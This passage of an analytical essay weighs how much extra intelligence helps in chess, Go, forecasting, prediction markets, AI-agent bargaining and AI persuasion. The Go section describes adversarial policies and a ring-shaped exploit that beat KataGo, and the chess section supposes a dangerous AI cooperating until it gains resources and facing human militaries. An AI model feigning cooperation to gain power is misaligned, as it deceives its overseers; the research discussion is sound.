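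Kaufman adds that an extra piece is worth more to better players. He estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece by accident. Extra resources are therefore a good defence against a cleverer opponent only for people who know how to use them.

### The ceiling set by draws

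Two competent players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent one of them is. Chess is much harder, but most experts think perfect play by both sides would also end in a draw. As players improve, they make fewer mistakes for an opponent to exploit, so it is harder for the better player to win.

If 90 percent of games end in draws, a player who wins all the others scores 55 percent, which corresponds to a rating lead of only 35 points. That lead can't grow unless the opponent makes more losing mistakes, however much the stronger player improves.

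Results between top programs fit this fairly well. The Top Chess Engine Championship ends each season with a 100-game match between two programs, and the winner in April 2026 scored 59 to 41. *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), a forum thread, lists scores between 41.5 and 48 for the losers in the previous six seasons. These results correspond to rating leads of about 14 to 63 points. The leads would probably be smaller if the organisers didn't choose unbalanced openings to produce more wins.

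Handicap games avoid the ceiling because the program has to outplay someone who starts with a winning position. This may be why the Leela Chess Zero team expects the handicap versions to keep improving much faster than programs can in standard chess. The ceiling also depends on the opponent. Two nearly perfect programs score close to 50 percent against each other, but either would beat almost any human nearly every time.

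### Go programs that lost to weak opponents

An Elo rating represents skill as a single number, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. This does not always hold in the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

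Its main method was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo misjudged the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts learned the method and beat KataGo consistently without help from a computer.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried to fix the weakness by training on examples of the attack, running repeated rounds of attack and defence, and using a different network design. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defence, mostly with variations on the same ring.

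A player can therefore be much stronger on average and still have a weakness that much weaker opponents can exploit. But the attackers needed a great deal of practice to find this one. They could play KataGo as often as they liked, and it did not learn from its losses. People facing an AI system in a real conflict might get only a few attempts.

### What chess leaves out

Both chess players see the whole board, but competitors in social life can hide their plans and resources. Secrecy can help a cleverer side prepare without its rivals noticing. It can also make cleverness less useful, since nobody can work out facts they have no evidence about.

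A chess player also can't recruit allies or persuade an enemy piece to change sides. Outside chess, several weaker rivals can combine against the strongest, as in the models of conquest, and a good negotiator may be able to divide them. The rules can change too. A government can ban a product or shut down a company during a contest, and a clever competitor may find a loophole.

Competitors outside chess rarely start from equal positions. In arguing about AI, the researcher Robert Miles compared humanity to an amateur who faces a grandmaster and can't expect to win. titotal replies that an amateur can win with enough extra pieces, and that if people caught a dangerous AI early, it might face all the world's militaries while still relying on humans for electricity. titotal also accepts that secrecy, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side. Leela's later results suggest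 that an extra queen gives much less protection than it seemed to in titotal's games, but nobody knows what real-world advantage would correspond to a queen.

A chess player who starts without a rook also has to play right away. In most real conflicts, the side with fewer resources can wait, and an AI system in that position would have good reason to cooperate until it had more resources.

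## Forecasting skill and what it earns

Forecasting resembles the contests that decide who gets money and power more than chess does, because it involves real events, hidden information and many other people. Researchers can still measure forecasting skill quite precisely by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

The usual measure of forecasting skill is the Brier score, the mean squared error of probability forecasts, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 percent chance that a central bank will cut interest rates and a 30 percent chance that a prime minister will resign. If the bank cuts rates and the prime minister stays, the errors are 0.1 and 0.3. Their squares are 0.01 and 0.09, so the score is 0.05. If the prime minister resigns, the second error is 0.7 and the score is 0.25, the same as for someone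 who said 50 percent both times. Forecasters can expect to score best by reporting the probabilities they believe.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, had five university teams compete to predict world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. Volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree answered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. A question stayed open for 102 days on average, and volunteers could change their forecasts until it closed.

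After the first year, the researchers took the five most accurate people from each of 12 experimental groups, roughly the top 2 percent. They called these 60 people superforecasters and put them in five elite teams. The table gives second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open at least a month. The tournament used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so the published figures are halved here to fit a scale from 0 to 1.

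| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Ordinary team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Ordinary team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, the superforecasters' score was about half that of untrained people working alone (lower is better). The superforecasters did about as well as someone who always gave 69 percent to the outcome that happened, and the untrained group did about as well as someone who always gave it 56 percent.

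*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters kept their accuracy two years in a row. If they had simply been lucky in the first year, they would have fallen back toward the average in the second. However, their lasting lead was probably not all personal skill. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. On a bell curve, the top 2 percent average 2.4 SD above the mean, so at that correlation they should fall to about 1.6 SD the following year. The superforecasters may have avoided this drop because they worked in elite teams and put in extra effort.

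### Intelligence, training, teamwork and effort

The researchers assigned training and teams at random, so the effects of both are fairly clear. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training in probability improved scores by 6 to 11 percent. Teamwork helped more. In the middle two weeks, untrained people in ordinary teams scored 18 percent better than untrained people working alone.

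Training people and putting them in ordinary teams closed more than half of the gap between superforecasters and untrained people working alone. So a group that is behind in forecasting can catch up a good deal without recruiting more intelligent people.

Superforecasters also worked much harder. They made 7.8 predictions per question on average, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and they answered 95 questions rather than 61. Frequent updating matters because old forecasts become outdated. When participants said early on that an outcome was certain, they were right only about 70 percent of the time. But nobody assigned effort at random, and people who are good at forecasting may work harder because they enjoy it more.

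The evidence on intelligence is also only a correlation. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants. The best forecasters were better at inductive reasoning and spotting patterns, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. According to AI Impacts, all the predictors together had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, and so accounted for about 41 percent of the variation in it. Intelligence was only one of these predictors, so most of the variation came from other things. The participants were already more intelligent than average, though, so range restriction probably makes the effect of intelligence look smaller than it is.

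### The best forecasters and the crowd

The simple average of a crowd's forecasts is hard to beat. Suppose three people give chances of 50, 70 and 90 percent to an event that then happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117, but their average forecast of 70 percent has a squared error of 0.09. The squared error of an average forecast always equals the average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. So whenever people disagree, their average forecast has a smaller squared error than they have on average, although the best forecaster may still do better.

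The Good Judgment Project improved on the plain average by giving some forecasters more weight, discounting old forecasts and pushing the result toward 0 or 100 percent. The last step makes sense when people have different evidence. If two people start at even odds and each sees separate evidence that justifies 70 percent, their combined evidence justifies about 84 percent.

The size of the superforecasters' lead depends on the group they are compared with. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the median forecast of ordinary members of the public once ranked second on ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores people and AI systems on large sets of questions. Only the superforecasters' median ranked higher.

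Prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events, are harder to beat. Some ForecastBench questions come from these markets and similar platforms, and forecasters see the current price or crowd forecast when they answer. By August 2026, the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, most of them AI systems. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that 442 of them did worse than the price they were given. After correction for the number of tests, none did reliably better, and only two came close, one of which was the superforecasters' median.

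The top of the skill distribution therefore seems compressed. Forecasters can be far worse than the market price, but even the best are hardly ahead of it. The cutoff for superforecasters also doesn't mark a natural gap in skill, since the researchers would have picked 60 people whatever the scores were. Because luck makes the best forecasters hard to identify, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise a tournament organiser to start with thousands of forecasters and at least 100 questions, then pick the top 2 percent. Any large company or government could afford to do this, so a lead in forecasting may be fairly easy for rivals to buy.

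### How far ahead skill helps

In the first week of a question, untrained people working alone scored 0.230, barely better than the 0.25 that someone gets by answering 50 percent to every yes-or-no question. Superforecasters scored 0.125 that week, slightly better than the untrained group did in the last week, so their skill gave them the equivalent of at least several weeks' warning. Their lead over the untrained group was about the same throughout, at 0.105 in the first week and 0.095 in the last.

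The advantage may nearly disappear for forecasts several years ahead. Starting in 1988, Tetlock asked professionals to make political forecasts up to five years ahead. Mellers, Stone and colleagues write that these experts often had trouble beating simple statistical models or even chance. But nobody had selected them for accuracy, so superforecasters might have done better.

Unpredictability limits the value of forecasting skill, as the Brier score shows (lower scores are better). Suppose that everything anyone could know about a distant election gives one party a 40 percent chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 40 percent and can expect a score of 0.24, while someone who says 50 percent can expect 0.25. The difference of 0.01, which is the square of the gap between the two forecasts, is the largest expected advantage that any amount of intelligence could give over the person who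 says 50 percent.

One question in the tournament asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent and lowered their forecasts as the deadline approached. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with broken glass. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.66 scored by untrained people working alone, although the teams' low forecasts were probably reasonable.

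Unpredictability limits how much intelligence can help with any single forecast, which supports the argument from chaos made by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. But the limit is much looser over short periods, and many competitors only need to be right about the next few months. A company that predicts demand slightly better than its rivals every quarter can benefit twenty times in five years without ever making a five-year forecast. Control over an event also makes it easier to predict. For example, a prime minister can predict their own resignation better than any superforecaster can.

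### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported ForecastBench scores, where lower is better, of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and 0.102 for a version of Grok run a year later. Superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017, about one more year of progress. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms.

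The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the original project, has an interest in defending its forecasters, but some of its objections are reasonable. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster's point that if enough systems try, one will eventually pass by chance. Its *Not So Fast* adds that people could use databases to settle some of the supposedly harder questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

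The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving professional forecasters and AI systems the same new questions. The table shows how a team of the best AI systems scored against a team of professionals (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's score | Statistically significant human lead |
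|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The best individual humans kept a small lead over AI systems in the summer of 2026. Four of the ten professionals outranked every AI system, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The AI team's score depended on which systems were included. A team of the ten best systems nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

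AI did better in open tournaments. On 20 August 2026 an AI system led the Metaculus Cup with 661 points to the best human's 621 (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at such forecasting. Their prediction has not clearly failed yet, since AI is roughly level with top humans overall.

The bigger difference may be in speed. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. An organisation could therefore get good forecasts on thousands of questions that it would never pay people to study, even if no forecast was better than a superforecaster's.

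AI is less proven on the questions that matter most for decisions, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like this one, and experts think they still trail the top superforecasters. Both humans and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it then solved one.

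### What an edge is worth in a bet

A small edge in accuracy can earn a lot of money if the forecaster can keep reinvesting. Suppose someone bets at even odds, wins each bet with probability p and stakes a fraction f of their wealth every time. Their long-run growth rate per bet is

g = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f = 2p − 1. A forecaster who is right 55 percent of the time should therefore stake 10 percent of their wealth. The last column of the table gives the typical (median) result.

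| Chance of winning | Best stake | Growth per bet | €1,000 after 500 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | €1,000 |
| 51% | 2% | 0.02% | €1,105 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.5% | €12,200 |
| 60% | 20% | 2.0% | €23.6 million |

For small edges, the growth rate is about 2(p − 0.5)², so doubling the edge makes wealth grow about four times as fast. The squared term is also the forecaster's expected lead in Brier score over someone who always says 50 percent. If a well-calibrated forecaster had a Brier lead of 0.015 over market prices near 50 percent, wealth would grow by about 3 percent per bet. AI systems' Brier scores on ForecastBench improve by about 0.015 a year, but the systems have to beat the market price to make money.

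The growth slows once the bets are large enough to move the price. Suppose a contract pays €1 if an event happens and starts at 50 cents, and every €10,000 a trader spends raises the price by 1 cent. A trader who knows the true chance is 60 percent should buy until the price reaches 60 cents. That takes €100,000 and earns an expected profit of about €9,400. If the true chance is 55 percent, the expected profit is about €2,400. Doubling the edge still roughly quadruples the profit. But a trader with €10 million can't earn more from this market than one with €100,000, so wealth then grows by a steady amount rather than exponentially.

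In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander recounts meeting the founder of a forecasting company who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This is mathematically possible, since a bettor with a 60 percent chance of winning at even odds would typically need about 540 bets, or two to three a day. Near the end, though, the best stake would be almost $400,000 per bet, which would move the price in many markets. Founders whose systems lost money also had less reason to talk about it.

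### Who makes money on prediction markets

A small share of users takes most of the profits on prediction markets. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) examined 588 million trades on Polymarket, the largest of these markets, and found that the top 1 percent of users who made a profit took 76.5 percent of all profits. In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2026) found that 69 percent of 1.54 million accounts had lost money by October 2026.

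This resembles a superstar market, but luck can also concentrate profits when a few people bet far more than everyone else. Roberto Gomez-Cram and his colleagues tried to separate luck from skill by randomly switching purchases and sales in each account's record 10,000 times, to see how often chance alone would do as well. Gomez-Cram's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* says that about 3 percent of accounts profit persistently. LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* reports that these skilled traders and a tiny group of market makers, who constantly offer to buy and sell, took more than 30 percent of the profits. But only 44 percent of the skilled traders still tested as skilled on other events.

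According to crypto.news, only 12 percent of the top earners were in the skilled group, and about 60 percent of the "lucky winners" lost money when the researchers tested them on other events. Large winnings on Polymarket are therefore weak evidence of unusual foresight, though some of the other top earners may be skilled traders who made too few bets to prove it.

Some of the profit comes from skills other than predicting what will happen. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders tend to post offers at a set price and wait, while unsuccessful ones accept offers that others have posted. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) splits Polymarket profits into those from predicting whether events would happen and those from predicting when. It estimates that 1.4 to 3.8 percent of accounts with enough bets to assess had real skill at predicting when, and almost none had real skill at predicting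 whether.

Trading a lot isn't enough to make a profit either. The Pew Research Center found that the typical Polymarket user with at least 1,000 trades lost about $140 in six weeks. But *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that in Kalshi's election markets, people who made more than 5,000 trades earned, as a group, 1.5 percent of the money they traded, while people who traded only once lost 56 percent. The frequent traders were 0.2 percent of users and accounted for 79 percent of the volume.

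Rivals can see successful traders' bets on Polymarket, but copying them doesn't reliably make money. Jia and Sun built a system that copied accounts with good records within five minutes of each trade. It spent $20.36 on 20 real purchases and lost $3.04. In 13 cases it paid more than the original trader had, but the average difference was about 0.6 cents per share, too little to explain the loss. Twenty bets are too few to rule out bad luck. A simulation with 283 purchases made a profit, but it would have lost money without its best trade.

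### Intelligence and stock returns

Unlike the studies above, *IQ, Trading Behavior, and Performance* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2012) used a measure of traders' intelligence, matching men's test scores from the Finnish army to their share trades. Men with high scores picked better shares, timed their trades better and got better prices. Intelligence therefore seems to help private investors, many of whom trade against less able people.

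An edge is worth much less among professionals, who trade largely against each other. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French (2010) compared the returns of American mutual funds with simulated returns for funds whose managers had no skill. Few funds beat the market by enough to cover their costs, though before costs there was some evidence of skill among the very best. Fund managers are probably much more able than the average investor, but so are the other people trying to profit from the same information.

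A skilled trader also gains mostly money, because trading on a forecast reveals it to others. The skilled minority in Gomez-Cram's study moves prices toward the truth, and anyone can read those prices for free. In one of his other studies, prediction markets correctly forecast 78 percent of company earnings results a day in advance, compared with 62 percent for Wall Street analysts. The companies' competitors can use these forecasts as easily as the traders who produced them. A government or company that keeps good forecasts secret gives up the trading profits but can act before its rivals, if it has the money, staff or authority to do so.

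## Experiments on bargaining and persuasion

Bargaining and persuasion are closer than forecasting to power-over, or control of other people, because they require getting another person to agree, while a forecaster can profit without dealing with anyone in particular. Researchers can study bargaining and persuasion in experiments where they know a good deal about each side's ability and exactly what each side gained.

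### Guessing and cooperating

In *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium* (2016), the economists David Gill and Victoria Prowse had 780 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each student picked a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to 70 percent of the group's average won $6. The same three students played ten rounds together.

Players who reason perfectly, and expect the others to do the same, all choose 0, but 0 is a poor choice against ordinary opponents. If the other two choose 35 and 50, a player who chooses 0 brings the average down to 28.3. The target is then 19.8, so the player who chose 35 wins. A choice of 25 would have won. To do well, a player has to guess how far ahead the others are thinking and think slightly further ahead.

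Students who scored higher on a test of abstract puzzles chose numbers closer to 0 and earned more money. They also thought further ahead when their opponents were more able, but lower-scoring students did not. The prize was $6 in every round, so whatever the higher-scoring students gained, the others in their group lost. Winning one round gave a player no extra resources for the next.

In other games, much of the benefit of intelligence comes from cooperation. For *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos sorted people into groups of higher and lower ability and had the members of each group play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another. If both players cooperated, each got 48 points, and if both defected, each got 25. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12.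 After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another round with the same partner.

A player who defects against a cooperating partner gains 2 points in that round. If the partner then stops cooperating, the player loses 23 points in every later round. Three more rounds follow on average, so the total loss is about 69 points. The higher- and lower-intelligence groups cooperated about equally often at first, but with experience the more intelligent groups came to cooperate much more. A pair that always cooperates earns 92 percent more than a pair that never does, and neither player gains by taking points from the other.

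In *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022), the same economists put people of different ability in the same groups. Compared with people of similar ability who played only with each other, the less able players did better and the more able players did worse. So the more able players in the first experiment had earned well partly because their partners were able too. This fits Patel's explanation of why IQ predicts success better for nations than for individuals.

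### A marketplace run by AI agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether a better AI model gets better prices for the person it represents. In December 2025 the company, which makes the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees $100 each to spend on one another's belongings. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's AI agent then posted offers and haggled in the office chat system, and the employees could not step in.

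Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The table shows how much better Opus did than Haiku.

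| Measure | Advantage of Opus |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 7 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |

Opus's gain per deal was 12 or 13 percent of the mean price of $20.05. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Most differences were much smaller. Employees averaged five or six deals each, so the better prices would have been worth roughly $15 per person.

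The true effect on prices may be somewhat smaller. Anthropic notes that the completed deals were not a random selection, and Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities. The models are also more than one tier apart, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes between them.

The employees with the weaker model did not notice that they were losing. Employees rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 employees who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. A small advantage may be more likely to compound when the people losing don't notice it, because they have no reason to copy the winner.

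Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices to begin with.

### Creating value and capturing it

A negotiator can do better by increasing a deal's surplus, which is the total gain to both sides, or by taking a larger share of it. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured the two effects separately in 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

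In each negotiation, a seller and a buyer had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Each unit cost the seller $30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for $60. Only the buyer knew whether customers would want about 80 units or about 40.

Suppose that demand is about 80 units. An order of 80 then creates an expected surplus of about $2,160, while an order of 60 creates only about $1,795, so the buyer and seller together lose about $365 by ordering 60. The payment determines how they split the surplus. If the buyer pays $2,400 for 80 units, the seller only covers its costs and the buyer gets the whole surplus. If the buyer pays about $4,560, the seller gets all of it.

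More capable models created more value and made fewer harmful mistakes. In the table, each model negotiates with a copy of itself.

| Model tier | Share of the possible surplus created | Deals in which one side could expect a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Middle | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 19.2% |

Returns diminish here because the middle tier already creates almost all of the possible surplus. Nearly all the loss-making deals came from the two oldest models, which did not reason step by step before answering.

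The split of the surplus depended mostly on patience. The researchers told both agents how quickly a deal would lose value for each of them. For a side with a patience of 0.9, a deal loses 10 percent of its value with each round of delay, and at 0.4 it loses 60 percent, so an impatient side has good reason to accept a poor offer. Buyers got 71 percent of the surplus when they were much more patient than the seller, and 40 percent when they were much less patient.

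Liang and Xu varied the models' tier, their patience, the buyer's demand and which side made the first offer. Together, these four factors explain only 7 percent of the variation in efficiency and 15 percent of the variation in how the sides split the surplus. Tier accounts for 66 percent of the explained variation in efficiency, and patience for 7 percent. For the split, patience accounts for 90 percent of the explained variation and tier for 8 percent.

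The 8 percent figure is also poor evidence about the effect of a cognitive edge, because both sides always used the same model. The 90 percent figure partly reflects how widely the researchers varied patience.

A better test is a separate set of negotiations between OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.2 and its smaller GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 got 65 percent of the surplus as the seller and 52 percent as the buyer, so a lead of one tier changed an even split into roughly 59 to 41 on average. GPT-5.2 did better as a seller partly by holding out longer. Swapping the models' roles changed the buyer's share by 17 percentage points, while reversing which side was more patient changed it by about 40.

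Outside the laboratory, patience often comes from having savings, time or other offers, so a less intelligent negotiator with these advantages may do better than a more intelligent one without them. Even the best negotiator can't get more than the whole surplus unless the other side makes a mistake, so the gain from being more skilled has to level off in any single deal. A company can still gain a lot from many small deals. Liang and Xu report that Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers.

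### Why a strong model sold badly

When flagship models from different companies bargained with each other, their general ability did not predict which one got more of the surplus. The table gives each model's average share against the other two.

| Model | As buyer | As seller | Average of both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 67% | 48% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 55% | 43% | 49% |
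| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 60% | 27% | 44% |

Qwen3-Max created 98.7 percent of the possible surplus when it bargained with itself, slightly more than GPT-5.2. It also did better than GPT-5.2 as a buyer. But it did poorly as a seller, keeping only 21 percent of the surplus against Gemini-3-Pro and 34 percent against GPT-5.2.

The likely reason is how it set prices. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to wait for an offer and then answer with its own costs plus a margin, which ignores how much the goods are worth to the buyer. Gemini-3-Pro claimed 82 to 92 percent of the surplus in its first offer, which left it plenty of room to make concessions. The experiment cannot show which part of each company's training produced these habits. But the habits had about as much effect as a difference of one capability tier, and a company could probably change them without making its model more intelligent.

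### Knowing what the other side wants

A more intelligent negotiator should be better at working out what the other side wants. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that AI models do this well but seldom benefit from it. Two agents running the model Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. In some trials, one agent received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

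There is no sign that the list helped sellers. On a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is a perfect deal, sellers averaged 0.45 when neither side had a list and 0.40 when only sellers had one. Their buyers' average rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The fall in the sellers' score could be due to chance.

The sellers' written reasoning usually named the buyer's priorities correctly, but the sellers used this knowledge to please the buyer instead of asking for something in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

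Cosentino and colleagues then made both agents write down what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer. This did not make the deals more efficient. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, behaved similarly. These results may reflect how companies trained the models more than they reflect intelligence in general, since many models learn to be helpful to whoever they are talking to.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) go further in *LLM Rationalis?* and conclude that better models do not negotiate better. Their evidence is weak. They tested four small OpenAI models on the sale of a house, and each model bargained only with itself, so none had an advantage over its opponent. The models did bargain differently from people. Pairs of people typically settled on $230,000, halfway between the lowest price the seller could accept and the highest the buyer could pay. Two of the models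 typically settled on the seller's minimum of $225,000.

### Whether larger models persuade better

Persuasion tests power over others more directly, because success means changing what another person thinks or does. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write short messages on ten American political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. Making a model ten times larger added about 2.9 points.

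Most of that gain seemed to come from basic competence. Larger models were more reliable at writing clear text that stayed on the topic and argued for the assigned side. Once the researchers accounted for this, size made no clear difference. The best models already did these things perfectly, so the researchers expected little further gain from larger ones.

Conversations were more persuasive than single messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The table shows how much different changes added to the effect on people's opinions.

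| Change | Extra effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of 12 or more draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

Returns to computing power therefore diminish sharply. If each tenfold increase adds 1.6 points, doubling it adds about 0.5 points and a 10 percent lead adds less than 0.1. A developer with slightly more computing power than its rivals would get almost no persuasive advantage from it. The researchers found no reliable effect of size among models that companies had already trained for public use.

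Later training mattered more than size, but rivals may be able to copy it. The researchers trained a second model to predict which draft reply would change the listener's mind most, and used it to choose among drafts. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, which is far larger.

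More persuasive models were also often less accurate. The newer version of GPT-4o made many more factual claims than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was 13 percentage points lower. But telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a side effect of making so many claims.

Results published in 2026 suggest that newer models are still becoming more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments, in August and November 2025. Both experiments included Grok 4, so it can serve as a rough baseline for comparing models across the two. The table shows how much more each company's model changed people's support for a higher minimum wage than Grok 4 did, in percentage points.

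| Company | Model in August | Lead over Grok 4 | Model in November | Lead over Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.4 | Gemini 3 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | −1.0 | GPT-5 | 3.8 |

All three companies' newer models had a larger lead than their older ones. But each lead is uncertain by several points, and the models argued only against a higher minimum wage in August, whereas they argued both sides in November. The increases could be partly or entirely due to chance.

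*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports a strong positive correlation between models' general capability and their success at persuading people. This is consistent with the small effect of computing power, because capability also depends on how companies train their models. Returns to scale flatten, but better training may keep making models more persuasive for some time.

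### AI against human persuaders

In an early trial with 900 people, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with human debaters. GPT-4 had a success rate of 64 percent when it had personal information about its opponent, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). Such information added little in the larger study, so it is probably not the main reason that AI persuades people well.

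Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI systems against much stronger human opponents. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The experts could win up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The table compares how far each group moved opinions, in percentage points.

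| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Elite debaters moved opinions only 3.6 points further than ordinary people did, despite years of competition, more preparation and bigger rewards. This suggests that even a very large advantage in human skill has a fairly small effect in short written conversations, although nobody measured the participants' intelligence.

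AI's lead came mostly from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI wrote 294 words in less than a second and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours studying and practising against it. Without those limits, AI beat the same debaters by 4.1 points.

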